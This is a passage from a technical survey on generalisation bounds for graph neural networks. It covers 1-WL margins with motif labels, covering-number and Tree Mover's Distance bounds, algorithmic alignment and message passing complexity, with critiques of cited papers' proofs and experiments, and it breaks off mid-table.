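The simplest vectors to study come from 1-WL itself and count the nodes of each colour in every round. Dividing each vector by its length gives $r=1$ and a bound of order $1/\lambda^2$. Franks and colleagues prove the same bound for 1-WL with motif labels, which record whether a node belongs to a given motif. Adding a motif therefore changes the bound only by changing the margin.

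A wide enough message-passing network can compute these vectors, so the result extends to networks that apply a linear classifier to them. It does not cover message-passing networks in general, because further nonlinear layers can separate classes that no hyperplane can.

### Motifs that create a margin

The two triangles and the six-node ring have the same 1-WL vector, so the distance between them is 0 and there is no margin. If each node starts with a label for whether it lies in a triangle, the two graphs share no colours. Their normalised vectors are perpendicular, so the distance is $\sqrt2$ and $1/\lambda^2$ is 2.

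A motif can also help when 1-WL already distinguishes all the graphs. For example, suppose four graphs have one, two, three and four isolated nodes, respectively. The first and third also contain two triangles and form class A, while the second and fourth also contain a six-node ring and form class B. After one round, 1-WL counts the nodes with two neighbours and the nodes with none, which gives the vectors (6, 1), (6, 2), (6, 3) and (6, 4). All four differ, but they lie on a line and the classes alternate along it, so no hyperplane separates A from B.

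With triangle labels, the counts of isolated, triangle and ring nodes after one round are (1, 6, 0) and (3, 6, 0) for class A, and (2, 0, 6) and (4, 0, 6) for class B. The classes are now $\sqrt{72}\approx8.49$ apart, which gives a margin of $\lambda\approx4.24$. All four vectors fit in a ball of radius $r=4.5$, so $r^2/\lambda^2=20.25/18\approx1.1$.

Franks and colleagues built 1,000 graphs of this kind at each of four sizes. A linear classifier on 1-WL vectors scored about 47% on test graphs, and a message-passing network scored 48% to 49%. With the motif, both scored 100%. A nonlinear network can represent an alternating rule on graphs that 1-WL distinguishes, so a limited ability to tell pairs of graphs apart does not explain the network's failure. Without the training accuracies, one cannot tell whether the network failed to fit the training graphs or fitted them but did not generalise.

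The margin bound does not explain the perfect scores either. With the motif, the margin was 0.006 for 16-node graphs, so $1/\lambda^2$ was about 28,000, far more than the 900 training graphs. For 128-node graphs, the margin was 0.062 and $1/\lambda^2$ was about 260, which is below the number of training graphs but still too large for a strong guarantee.

### A motif that reduces the margin

Extra colours can also bring two graphs closer together. Let graph $G$ consist of two groups of five nodes, with every node adjacent to all five nodes of the other group, plus ten isolated nodes. Let graph $H$ consist of a triangle, a ring of seven nodes and ten isolated nodes. Listing the counts for round 0 and then round 1, the 1-WL vectors are

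$$G:(20,\;10,0,10),\qquad H:(20,\;0,10,10).$$

Both have squared length 600 and their inner product is 500, so the squared distance after normalising is $2-2\cdot500/600=0.333$ and the distance is 0.577. With triangle labels, the vectors become

$$G:(0,20,\;10,0,0,10),\qquad H:(3,17,\;0,3,7,10).$$

The squared lengths are now 600 and 456 and the inner product is 440. The distance falls to 0.564, and $1/\lambda^2$ rises from 12 to 12.6.

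This happens because the motif splits a group of ten nodes in $H$ into groups of three and seven. A count of ten contributes 100 to the squared distance, whereas counts of three and seven contribute 9 + 49 = 58. The new colours in round 0 add 18, which does not make up the loss.

Franks and colleagues use a complete graph on ten nodes in this example instead of the two groups of five. That version does not work, because every node of a complete graph lies in a triangle, so the motif increases the distance to 0.771. The vectors in their proof fit a graph without triangles, such as the one used here.

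The Weisfeiler-Leman optimal assignment kernel avoids the problem by comparing colour counts differently. It takes the smaller of the two graphs' counts for each colour and adds these up over all rounds. The resulting similarity between $G$ and $H$ is 20 + 10 = 30 without the motif and 17 + 10 = 27 with it. Splitting a colour can never increase this similarity, so it can never reduce the distance.

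Larger distances do not guarantee a larger margin, because graphs of the same class may also move apart. The squared distance between a weighted average of one class and a weighted average of the other equals the average squared distance between the classes, minus half the average squared distance within each class. Franks and colleagues conclude that the margin grows if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes exceeds the largest increase between graphs of the same class. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires the labels. Expressive power alone therefore does not determine whether a motif will help.

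### Gradient flow toward the maximum margin

Franks and colleagues also examine whether training finds a hyperplane with a large margin. They consider gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on linear message-passing networks, in which each node adds its neighbours' vectors to its own and multiplies the sum by a weight matrix. With $L$ layers, the output for a graph with adjacency matrix $A$ and node features $X$ is

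$$\hat y=W_L\cdots W_1\,X(A+I)^L\mathbf 1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones that adds up the nodes. Each graph therefore contributes a fixed vector $X(A+I)^L\mathbf 1$, and training changes only the product of the weight matrices.

Franks and colleagues prove that the direction of this product converges to the one with the largest margin. They assume that some setting of the weights classifies every training graph correctly, that the loss is $e^{-y\hat y}$ for labels $y=\pm1$, and that the training vectors nearest the boundary span the whole feature space. The proof uses an alignment result that also requires a condition on the starting weights.

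The exponential loss explains the convergence. Once every training graph is on the correct side of the decision boundary, the loss can approach zero only if the weights keep growing. If two graphs have $y\hat y$ equal to 10 and 20, the first graph's loss is about 22,000 times the second's, so the graphs nearest the boundary almost completely determine the gradient.

The result covers only networks with no nonlinear functions between the layers and no constant term. If every node has the feature 1, such a network gives all graphs outputs of the same sign, so it needs informative node features, such as motif labels, to separate two classes. The theorem also describes the limit of infinite training time and gives no rate of convergence. For nonlinear networks, Franks and colleagues leave open when stochastic gradient descent reaches a large margin and how expressive power affects this.

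### Measured margins and test accuracy

Franks and colleagues also generated sets of 1,000 random graphs with 20 nodes each, in which an edge joins each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. A graph's class is the number of copies of a given motif it contains. The table gives the training and test accuracy, in per cent, of linear classifiers on normalised 1-WL vectors when the motif is a ring of four nodes.

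| Edge probability | Without motif labels | With motif labels | Margin with labels | $1/\lambda^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1 / 92.3 | 100 / 99.9 | 0.037 | 730 |
| 0.1 | 89.7 / 46.8 | 100 / 98.2 | 0.009 | 12,000 |
| 0.2 | 48.7 / 5.4 | 100 / 78.9 | 0.002 | 250,000 |
| 0.3 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 100 / 7.3 | 0.002 | 250,000 |

The motif labels eliminated the training error and raised test accuracy at every density, but this is a favourable test because the labels mark exactly the pattern that defines the classes.

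From the first row to the third, the margin falls as the generalisation gap grows, as the theory predicts. In the last two rows the margins are the same to three decimal places, but the gaps are 21 and 93 points. Denser graphs contain more rings, so there are probably more classes with fewer examples each, which a bound for two classes does not account for. When the motif was a triangle and the edge probability was 0.1, the classifier without motif labels had a larger margin than the one with them, 0.013 against 0.009, but it scored 42.1% on test graphs against 99.7%.

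On the PROTEINS data set, adding rings of three to six nodes reduced the margin from 0.090 to 0.050. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 11.8 to 27.2 points, and test accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.9%. On ENZYMES, adding rings of three and four nodes reduced the margin from 0.023 to 0.020 but raised test accuracy from 34.1% to 40.6%. Training accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changed. Motif labels also improved the message-passing networks on all five real data sets.

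These margins do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The linear classifier without motifs reached only 79.9% training accuracy on PROTEINS and 90.4% on ENZYMES, so it did not separate the classes, and its margin allows for some errors. Even if the theorem applied, a margin of 0.023 gives $1/\lambda^2\approx1{,}900$, more than three times the 540 training graphs in ENZYMES. The measured margins help to compare some classifiers, but the bounds are mostly vacuous.

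### Spread within classes and separation between them

The margin depends only on the graphs nearest the boundary. Li, Geerts and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bridging Generalization and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, use the whole distribution of each class instead. Since a message-passing network cannot separate graphs with the same 1-WL histogram, some function $f$ turns each histogram into the vector that the network assigns to the graph. For a confidence of $1-\delta$ and $m$ training graphs, the bound is

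$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E\big[W_1(T,T')\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

$T$ and $T'$ are two random samples of histograms from the same class, each the same size as that class in the training set. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance between them, averaged over samples and classes. The function $\rho$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and Lip denotes a Lipschitz constant. The gap here is the test error minus the fraction of training graphs for which $\rho$ is at most $\gamma$.

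If the graphs in a class are similar, two samples from it nearly coincide, and a Lipschitz network cannot do much worse on one than on the other. Replacing 1-WL with a stronger test may spread out the histograms and increase $W_1$, but it may also reduce $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. If the network's vectors are at most $B$ apart and different histograms are at least $S$ apart, then $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is at most $B/S$, so a test that increases $S$ lowers this bound.

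When the classes have a large margin, Li and colleagues divide the spread within classes by the separation between them. They derive this ratio from an upper limit on $\gamma$, which gives a lower limit on $1/\gamma$. Replacing $1/\gamma$ with a smaller quantity does not by itself preserve an upper bound, so the ratio is more reliable as a description of what helps than as a guarantee.

They illustrate the two quantities with four graphs from PROTEINS, two from each class, adding counts of rings of four nodes or of four-cliques.

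| Features | Distance within one class | Distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | 4.796 | 4.582 | 1.05 |
| With four-node rings | 4.123 | 4.511 | 0.91 |
| With four-cliques | 5.000 | 4.840 | 1.03 |

Li and colleagues present the cliques as a case where more expressive power worsens generalisation, because the distance within the class grows. But the distance between the classes also grows, and the ratio of the two distances is slightly better than for 1-WL. If only one of the two graphs represents the second class, 1-WL has the better ratio, at 1.00 compared with 1.09 for the cliques. Four graphs are too few to determine whether the cliques help.

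In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained networks with one to six layers on five data sets and computed the bound by sampling. On ENZYMES, the bound was between 6.2 and 7.9, while the measured gap in the loss was about 0.25. On PROTEINS, the bound was between 1.3 and 2.2, and the gap was at most 0.03. The bound was below 1 only on SIDER, a data set of drug side effects, where it ranged from 0.30 to 0.62 and the gap was just under 0.04.

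Li and colleagues compare these values with 1-WL counts, such as 595 for ENZYMES, which they call the VC bound. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because 595 is a number of graphs rather than an error rate. Earlier bounds based on weights and degrees, which they put at around $10^4$, are a fairer comparison.

The bound followed some changes in the gap. Adding motif counts raised both $W_1$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ on ENZYMES and lowered both on PROTEINS. On each data set, the gap moved in the same direction as the bound. Depth had a less consistent effect. As depth increased from one layer to six on ENZYMES, the bound fell from 7.9 to 6.2, while the accuracy gap rose from 25.4 to 28.9 points.

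Li and colleagues then normalised the networks' final vectors to reduce $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. For one layer on ENZYMES, this lowered the bound from 7.9 to 0.80 and the gap in accuracy from 25.4 to 14.7 points. The test error may not have fallen, because normalising may make the training data harder to fit.

Even the values below 1 are estimates rather than guarantees. Li and colleagues estimate $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ as the largest ratio of distances among training graphs, but new graphs may have larger ratios. The theorem also assumes that the network's graph vectors do not depend on the training sample, but the experiments train the network on that sample.

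### Covering the space of graphs with balls

Other bounds apply to networks that are Lipschitz with respect to a pseudometric on graphs. These bounds use the covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to contain every graph under consideration. If a few balls are enough, most new graphs will be close to a training graph, and the network's outputs for the two must be similar.

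To turn this into a bound, divide the pairs of graphs and labels into $K$ cells, one for each combination of a ball and a label. Two graphs in the same ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so if they have the same label, their losses differ by at most $2C\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The training set may also contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others. A standard inequality limits this imbalance. For $n$ training graphs and a loss between 0 and 1, a result that Xu and Mannor published in 2012 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

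$$\text{gap}\le2C\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Smaller balls reduce the first term but increase $K$.

Counting 1-WL classes is equivalent to using a pseudometric with only two values, 0 for pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot separate and a fixed positive distance for all other pairs. Each class then needs its own ball. *Covered Forest* (Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2024) improves on this with the Tree distance, which lets similar graphs from different classes share a ball. For two graphs with the same number of nodes and adjacency matrices $A$ and $B$, it measures how small $AS-SB$ can be when $S$ has nonnegative entries and all its rows and columns sum to 1. Such an $S$ can match a node in one graph partly to each of several nodes in the other.

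For the two triangles and the six-node ring, we can set every entry of $S$ to 1/6. Every node has two neighbours, so all entries of both $AS$ and $SB$ are 1/3 and the distance is 0. In general, the Tree distance is 0 exactly when 1-WL fails to separate two graphs. When 1-WL does separate them, the Tree distance measures how different they are, which 1-WL does not.

The effect on the bound can be large. For the two-class version of ENZYMES, with 540 training graphs and 95% confidence, 595 histograms and two labels give $K=1{,}190$, and the square root alone is 1.75. If 30 balls were enough, $K$ would be 60 and the square root would be 0.41. But with $C=5$, keeping the first term at 0.1 requires balls of radius 0.01, and 30 balls that small may cover very little.

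Large Lipschitz constants are a serious obstacle because the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of five layers can double distances, the whole network can multiply them by 32. But the constant $C$ also helps to distinguish true labels from random ones, because a network's output must change quickly to fit conflicting labels on similar graphs. A bound can use this only if it limits the weights or accounts for the trained network's constant.

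Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the Tree distance gives a strictly tighter analysis than counting 1-WL classes. Their method covers common losses such as cross-entropy. Because the pseudometric has to suit the architecture, they define a weaker test and a matching pseudometric for networks that average over neighbours.

Real-valued node features and graphs of unlimited size require a different construction. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2025) defines a pseudometric that compares the trees of messages reaching each node, using the earth mover's distance at every level. It adapts the Tree Mover's Distance, which other researchers have used for bounds that also depend on the labels. Two graphs are close under this pseudometric exactly when all the message-passing networks the paper considers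 produce similar outputs for both.

Rauchwerger and colleagues also add the limits of ever larger graphs to the space and prove that the enlarged space is compact, so finitely many balls of any given radius cover it. The node features must have limited length, and the networks must divide their sums by the number of nodes. Their generalisation bound then holds for any data distribution and any number of weights. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar bound that allows two identical graphs to have different labels, which often happens when measurements are noisy.

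Compactness guarantees that the number of balls is finite, but it may still be large. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that Rauchwerger and colleagues give no explicit limit on the covering number, so we cannot use their theorem to calculate how many training graphs a given guarantee requires.

*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to predictions about individual nodes and edges. For predictions about the nodes of one large graph, *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) uses a cover of the class of functions instead of the space of graphs. The logarithm of the covering number is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the logarithm of the number of nodes. For a network with 41,345 weights and a graph of 10,000 nodes, this product is about 380,000, so the guarantee would be vacuous unless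 the constants were very small.

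## Matching expressive power to the task

Two architectures can represent the same functions and still need very different amounts of data to learn them. To add up the values of 25 objects, a Deep Sets network only has to learn to read the value of one object, because the architecture repeats that step for every object and adds the results. A plain feedforward network takes all 25 objects as one list of numbers, so it has to learn the step separately for each object's position in the list. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into a theory called algorithmic alignment.

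### Algorithmic alignment

A network in this theory consists of $n$ modules, which are small feedforward networks such as $\phi$ and $\rho$ in Deep Sets. The functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ generate a target $g$ if putting each $f_i$ in place of module $i$ makes the whole network compute $g$. Let $\mathcal C(f_i,\epsilon,\delta)$ be the number of examples that module $i$ needs to learn $f_i$ with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs. The network aligns with $g$ at level $M$ if

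$$n\cdot\max_i\,\mathcal C(f_i,\epsilon,\delta)\le M.$$

A small $M$ means that every step is easy to learn. Xu and colleagues prove that $M$ examples are enough for the whole network to learn $g$, up to constant factors in $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. They assume that the modules are trained one after another, with the correct result of every intermediate step as a label. In practice, usually only the final answers are available as labels. The theorem also requires the learned modules to be Lipschitz and to change little when their training inputs change slightly.

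To compare architectures, one needs the cost of a single step. For a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent, the number of examples needed to learn $\sum_j\alpha_j(\beta_j\cdot x)^{p_j}$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j}+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where each power $p_j$ is 1 or an even number. Suppose the target is $\sum_{i,j}(x_i-x_j)^2$ for a set of $\ell$ numbers. A graph network that connects every pair of objects applies the same module to each pair and adds the results, so the module only has to learn $(x-y)^2$. Here $\beta=(1,-1)$ has length $\sqrt2$ and the power is 2, which makes the sum in the bound 4. A plain network has to learn all $\ell(\ell-1)$ nonzero terms at once. For 25 numbers its sum is 2,400, and in general its bound is larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$.

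However, the comparison ignores how the error grows with $\ell$. If the module is wrong by $\epsilon$ in the same direction on every pair, the total for 25 numbers is wrong by $600\epsilon$. Reducing the module's error to compensate would multiply the graph network's bound by a factor of order $\ell^4$, which more than cancels its advantage. This is a worst case, since errors on different pairs may partly cancel and each training set contains many pairs to learn from. The $\ell^2$ result therefore supports the claim that the module has a simpler job more strongly than the claim that the whole network needs $\ell^2$ times fewer examples.

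### Plain networks, Deep Sets and graph networks on four tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks of increasing complexity. They tuned every model until it fitted the training data perfectly, so differences in test accuracy come from the generalisation gap.

In the simplest task, each object is a treasure with a location, a value and a colour, and the network must predict the difference between the highest and lowest values. Deep Sets reached 96% test accuracy and the plain network reached 9%. When the treasures came sorted by value, the same plain architecture reached 100%, because it no longer had to learn to find the highest and lowest values and only had to subtract the first value from the last.

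A harder task is to name the colours of the two treasures that are farthest apart. Graph networks scored above 90% and Deep Sets scored 21%, because a sum over individual objects cannot directly compare pairs. If some $f$ satisfied $g(x,y)=f(x)+f(y)$ for a function $g$ that is zero exactly when $x=y$, setting $x=y$ would give $f(x)=0$ for every $x$, so $g$ would be zero even when $x \neq y$. In Deep Sets, $\rho$ therefore has to reconstruct the comparisons from the summed vector.

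Xu and colleagues attribute the failure entirely to generalisation, because Deep Sets can represent any continuous invariant function if it is wide enough. But a network of a given width may memorise its training sets without being able to represent the rule on all other sets. Some networks must be very wide to approximate Zweig and Bruna's pairwise function, so approximation error may also contribute to the 21%.

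The clearest case of alignment is finding shortest paths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the length of the best known path from a source to every node $u$:

$$d_k(u)=\min_v\big(d_{k-1}(v)+\mathrm{cost}(v,u)\big).$$

One round of message passing has the same form, so its modules only need to learn an addition and a minimum. A plain network or Deep Sets would have to learn the entire loop. Xu and colleagues used a game in which the network must also learn the costs from data. Only graph networks with at least four rounds generalised well. When the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 examples, test accuracy rose by 23% for the four-round network and by 0.2% for Deep Sets.

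Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds on these problems, but message passing reached 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. Xu and colleagues explain this by pointing to a faster version of the algorithm that also matches the network. The explanation is plausible, but it shows why the theory can't easily predict failure. Finding one algorithm that fits an architecture gives an upper bound on the data the architecture needs, whereas predicting that it will fail requires ruling out every algorithm that fits it, including unknown ones.

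The last task is subset sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to zero. Xu and colleagues built a network that applies one module to every subset and takes the maximum of the results. It reached 98% accuracy, while the other networks did much worse. It needs a lot of computation, though, because 20 numbers have more than a million subsets.

Subset sum has a well-known solution by dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. The algorithm goes through the numbers one at a time and records every total reachable so far, and it is fast when the numbers are small integers. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' argument that graph networks fail on subset sum because dynamic programming cannot solve problems this hard. The algorithm still does not match the structure of a graph network, because its table has an entry for each possible total,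 while the network has a vector for each number.

### Measuring how similar two graphs are

Nobody knows a short algorithm that decides whether a molecule causes mutations, so it is hard to say which architecture aligns with that task. A weaker assumption is that similar graphs tend to have the same label. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, use this assumption to study when extra expressive power helps, and find that it depends on which graphs count as similar.

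They start from the Tree Mover's Distance, which Chuang and Jegelka introduced in 2022. It unrolls every node into a tree. The node is the root, its neighbours are the children, the neighbours of those neighbours come next, and so on to a chosen depth. If two trees $a$ and $b$ have root features $x_a$ and $x_b$, the distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TD}(a,b)=\|x_a-x_b\|+w\,\min_\sigma\sum_i\mathrm{TD}\big(a_i,b_{\sigma(i)}\big).$$

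Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the subtrees directly below the two roots, $\sigma$ is the pairing of these subtrees with the smallest total distance, and $w$ is a weight. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank nodes with feature 0 make up the difference. The Tree Mover's Distance between two graphs is the sum of the distances between their trees, paired in the same way.

Suppose every node in a four-node path and a four-node star has the feature 1, and each tree contains only a root and its neighbours. With $w=1$, each missing neighbour adds 1 to the distance between two trees, so that distance is the difference between their roots' numbers of neighbours. The nodes have 1, 1, 2 and 2 neighbours in the path and 1, 1, 1 and 3 in the star, and the pairing with the smallest total distance gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. For the two triangles and the six-node ring, all the trees are identical at any depth,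 so the distance is 0.

Maskey and colleagues extend the distance to more expressive networks. Many such networks are equivalent to ordinary message passing on a modified graph, so the generalised distance is the Tree Mover's Distance between the modified graphs. A motif network adds motif counts to the node features, and a network on tuples replaces the nodes with tuples. With triangle counts, every node of the two triangles differs by 1 from every node of the ring. Each tree consists of a root and its two neighbours, so it contributes 3 to the distance, and the six trees contribute 18.

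A network built from Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz with respect to the distance suited to that network. For $T$ layers, the Lipschitz constant in the theorem is $2^T$ times the product of the functions' constants.

### Complexity and the distance from training to test graphs

Maskey and colleagues allow some randomness in the labels. They assume that $\eta_k(G)$, the probability that graph $G$ has label $k$, differs between two graphs by at most $C$ times the distance between them. For example, if $C=0.05$ and a molecule causes mutations with probability 0.9, a molecule at distance 2 from it must do so with probability at least 0.8.

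Their bound, in simplified form, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training labels:

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error at margin }\gamma+O\Big(\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{MC}}{N^{2\alpha}\gamma^{1/D}\delta}}_{\text{complexity}}+\underbrace{C\,\xi}_{\text{distance}}\Big).$$

$N$ is the number of training graphs, $D$ is the number of weight matrices and $\alpha$ is less than 1/4. The training error counts every graph whose correct class does not score more than $\gamma$ above every other class. The model complexity MC grows with the width, the size of the weights and the largest number of neighbours any node has. As $N$ grows, the complexity term shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

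The main text defines $\xi$ as the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. The proof in the appendix compares every test graph with every training graph, so it requires $\xi$ to be the largest distance between any such pair. If the only test graph is at distance 1 from one training graph and 10 from another, $\xi$ is 1 by the definition but 10 in the proof. Adding a training graph close to the test graphs can reduce $\xi$ as the main text defines it, but not as the proof uses it. The proof therefore does not support the conclusion that such additions shrink the distance term, although that conclusion is reasonable.

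The proof also assumes that the test error of randomly chosen networks with large weights rarely exceeds their training error by much. Maskey and colleagues call this assumption mild, but it assumes good generalisation for the networks that the rest of the argument cannot cover.

### Motifs that do not affect the labels

Extra motifs can enlarge the distance term because they add coordinates to the node features. An added coordinate can increase the distance between two feature vectors but cannot reduce it. The same is therefore true of the distances between trees and between graphs.

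Suppose the labels depend only on cycles of three and four nodes. One graph consists of a five-node ring and a seven-node ring, and another consists of two six-node rings. Both have 12 nodes with two neighbours each, and neither has a cycle of three or four nodes. The table gives the distance between the two graphs when the trees consist only of their roots.

| Cycle lengths counted | Distance |
|---|---|
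| 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 3 to 7 | $12\sqrt2\approx17.0$ |

The two graphs have the same label probabilities, but the longer cycles make them look very different. A network that counts these cycles may fail to apply what it learns from one graph to the other.

In a theorem by Maskey and colleagues, if a network counts exactly the motifs that the labels depend on, $\xi$ is the distance for that set of motifs. If it counts fewer, the same $\xi$ still applies, but the network may be unable to fit the training data, which raises the first term of the bound. If it counts more, the theorem replaces $\xi$ with the larger distance for the larger set.

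This does not prove that the distance term must grow, because the theorem keeps the old value of $C$. When distances increase, the label probabilities change more slowly per unit of distance, so a smaller $C$ may be enough. If the extra motifs doubled every distance, halving $C$ would keep the product the same. The term grows when the extra motifs add proportionally more to the largest distance than to the distances between graphs with different labels. As in the margin results of Franks and colleagues, whether extra motifs hurt depends on the labels.

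### An experiment with short cycles

To test this, Maskey and colleagues generated 3,000 random graphs with 35 to 55 nodes, joining each pair of nodes with probability 0.1. A graph's label is 1 if it has more cycles of three or four nodes than the median graph, and 0 otherwise. The count includes only cycles in a cycle basis, a set of cycles that can be combined, cancelling shared edges, to form all the others. For example, four nodes that are all joined to one another contain four triangles and three cycles of four nodes, but a basis has only three cycles.

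The table shows accuracies in per cent at the end of training. The most expressive network, a local version of a 2-WL network, is in the last row.

| Network | Training, 1 layer | Test, 1 layer | Test, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 99.1 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| With basis cycles of length 3 | 99.6 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| With basis cycles up to length 4 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 95.2 |
| With basis cycles up to length 7 | 99.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 |
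| With all cycles up to length 4 | 98.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| Subgraph network | 98.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Local 2-WL network | 98.7 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

All the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the large differences in test accuracy come from the generalisation gap. The network with exactly the relevant counts did best with one layer. Maskey and colleagues conclude that expressive power beyond what the task requires worsens generalisation.

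The evidence that additional expressive power harms performance is weak. Counting cycles up to length 7 instead of 4 lowered the score by only 1.3 points with one layer and not at all with five. The local 2-WL network scored 0.4 points below plain message passing, which is less than the spread between its own runs. On this task, the additional expressive power of the subgraph and 2-WL networks was mostly useless rather than harmful. These networks also differ from plain message passing in how they store and combine vectors, so even a clear difference in score could not be attributed to expressive power alone.

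The row for all cycles up to length 4 suggests a different explanation for the success of the basis counts. That network has the same architecture as the best one, and its features also describe cycles of three and four nodes, but it did no better than plain message passing. The basis counts contain the number that defines the label. If the network adds them up over the nodes, each cycle of length three contributes 3 and each cycle of length four contributes 4, so the network only has to learn a weighted sum and a threshold. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the hard steps of the algorithm are already done when the features are computed.

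The labels may even contain information that the other networks cannot obtain. A five-node ring with one chord has three cycles, of lengths 3, 4 and 5, and any two of them form a basis. The number of basis cycles up to length 4 is 2 if the basis consists of the two shortest cycles and 1 otherwise. If the program does not always choose the shortest cycles, the label can depend on how the nodes are numbered, and no invariant network can predict that part unless it receives the basis counts.

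On random graphs in which a few nodes have many neighbours, again only the relevant counts made a large difference. One-layer networks reached 76.2% without counts, 99.4% with counts of basis cycles up to length 4, and 98.9% with counts up to length 8.

### Random labels on molecules

Maskey and colleagues also repeated, on graphs, the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. They used three data sets of molecules, BZR, Mutagenicity and NCI109, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. They trained a four-layer message-passing network for up to 5,000 epochs, stopping once it reached 99% training accuracy.

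The network fitted the training labels at every noise level, although noisier labels took somewhat longer. Test accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased and reached chance when all the labels were random. The 1-WL limit therefore does not prevent memorisation on these data, presumably because 1-WL distinguishes nearly all the molecules.

The experiment shows that generalisation requires a relation between graphs and labels, but the constant $C$ does not measure the strength of this relation. If all labels, including those of the test graphs, are coin flips, $\eta_k(G)$ is 1/2 for every graph, so the assumption holds with $C=0$ and the distance term disappears. In general, replacing a fraction $p$ of all labels with random ones multiplies $C$ by $1-p$. The distance term therefore shrinks as the noise increases, and only the complexity term can reflect the growing gap, for instance if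 fitting noise requires larger weights or leaves a smaller margin.

Using the true labels, Maskey and colleagues sorted the test molecules by distance from the training set. Accuracy was highest for the nearest molecules and fell as they included more distant ones. This agrees with the theory, but molecule size may explain part of the effect. The Tree Mover's Distance sums over nodes and pads the smaller graph with blanks, so an unusually large molecule is far from most others whatever its structure.

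The computed bound also rose with the distance, as it must, because it contains $\xi$. Its values were of order $10^4$, far below the roughly $10^{16}$ for the bound of Liao and colleagues, but both bounds are vacuous. Maskey and colleagues recommend their bound as a qualitative guide rather than an estimate.

### Message passing complexity

The Tree Mover's Distance takes the relevant structure as given and measures how similar the graphs are. In *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025) instead ask how hard it is for a network to get the relevant information to the node where it is needed. Proofs about 1-WL assume that every message arrives intact, but in trained networks, information from distant nodes often fades or gets lost among other messages.

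Their measure uses a version of 1-WL in which messages can disappear. In each round, a node with $r$ neighbours receives each neighbour's colour with probability $1/(r+1)$, independently of the others, and keeps its own previous colour with the same probability. The message passing complexity of computing $f$ at node $v$ of graph $G$ is

$$\mathrm{MPC}(f_v,G)=-\log\Pr\big[\text{the colour of }v\text{ after }L\text{ rounds determines }f_v(G)\big].$$

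The complexity is 0 if the colour always determines the answer and infinite if it never does. The infinite case occurs exactly when the architecture cannot compute the function for that node, even if no messages are lost. The measure therefore keeps the impossibility results of 1-WL and also grades the difficulty of functions the architecture can compute. For networks that modify the graph, such as by adding nodes, the lossy test runs on the modified graph.

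Suppose a node must output the feature of a source five edges away, every node has three neighbours, and only one path of length five joins the two. With five layers, all five messages must survive. This happens with probability $4^{-5}=1/1{,}024$, so the complexity is 6.9. A common remedy is a virtual node, an extra node joined to all the others. In a graph of 100 nodes, the message reaches the virtual node with probability 1/101 and continues to its destination with probability 1/5, so the complexity for two layers is $\log505\approx6.2$. The advantage is small at this distance but grows with each further edge, which adds $\log4\approx1.4$ to the complexity of ordinary message passing, while the route through the virtual node always has two steps.

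Kemper and colleagues tested the complexity measure on three tasks. The first, which seems trivial, is to report a node's own initial feature. 1-WL never loses this information, so expressive power predicts no difficulty at any depth, but the complexity grows at least in proportion to the number of layers. For most architectures trained on 2,000 random graphs, test accuracy fell with every increase in complexity. Two architectures kept perfect accuracy at every depth because they pass each node's vector directly from layer to layer. The measure does not account for such details of the update, so it wrongly predicts that these networks will also lose accuracy.

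In the second task, nodes had to report the feature of a marked source at distance $D$. With five layers, every architecture except the one with a virtual node failed at $D=5$, although five layers are enough in theory. More distant sources also required more training data. Expressive power does not explain the result, because the virtual node does not help a network distinguish more graphs, and networks that can distinguish more graphs still failed.

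The third task asks a node to list the labels of all the nodes on a cycle that passes through it. Every node has a unique label, so even 1-WL has enough information. For a cycle of $s$ nodes in a graph where each node has $r$ neighbours, Kemper and colleagues prove these bounds on the average complexity, provided that the number of layers is the minimum and there is no other cycle nearby:

| Architecture | Complexity | For $s=10$, $r=4$ |
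|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | at least $s\log r$ | at least 13.9 |
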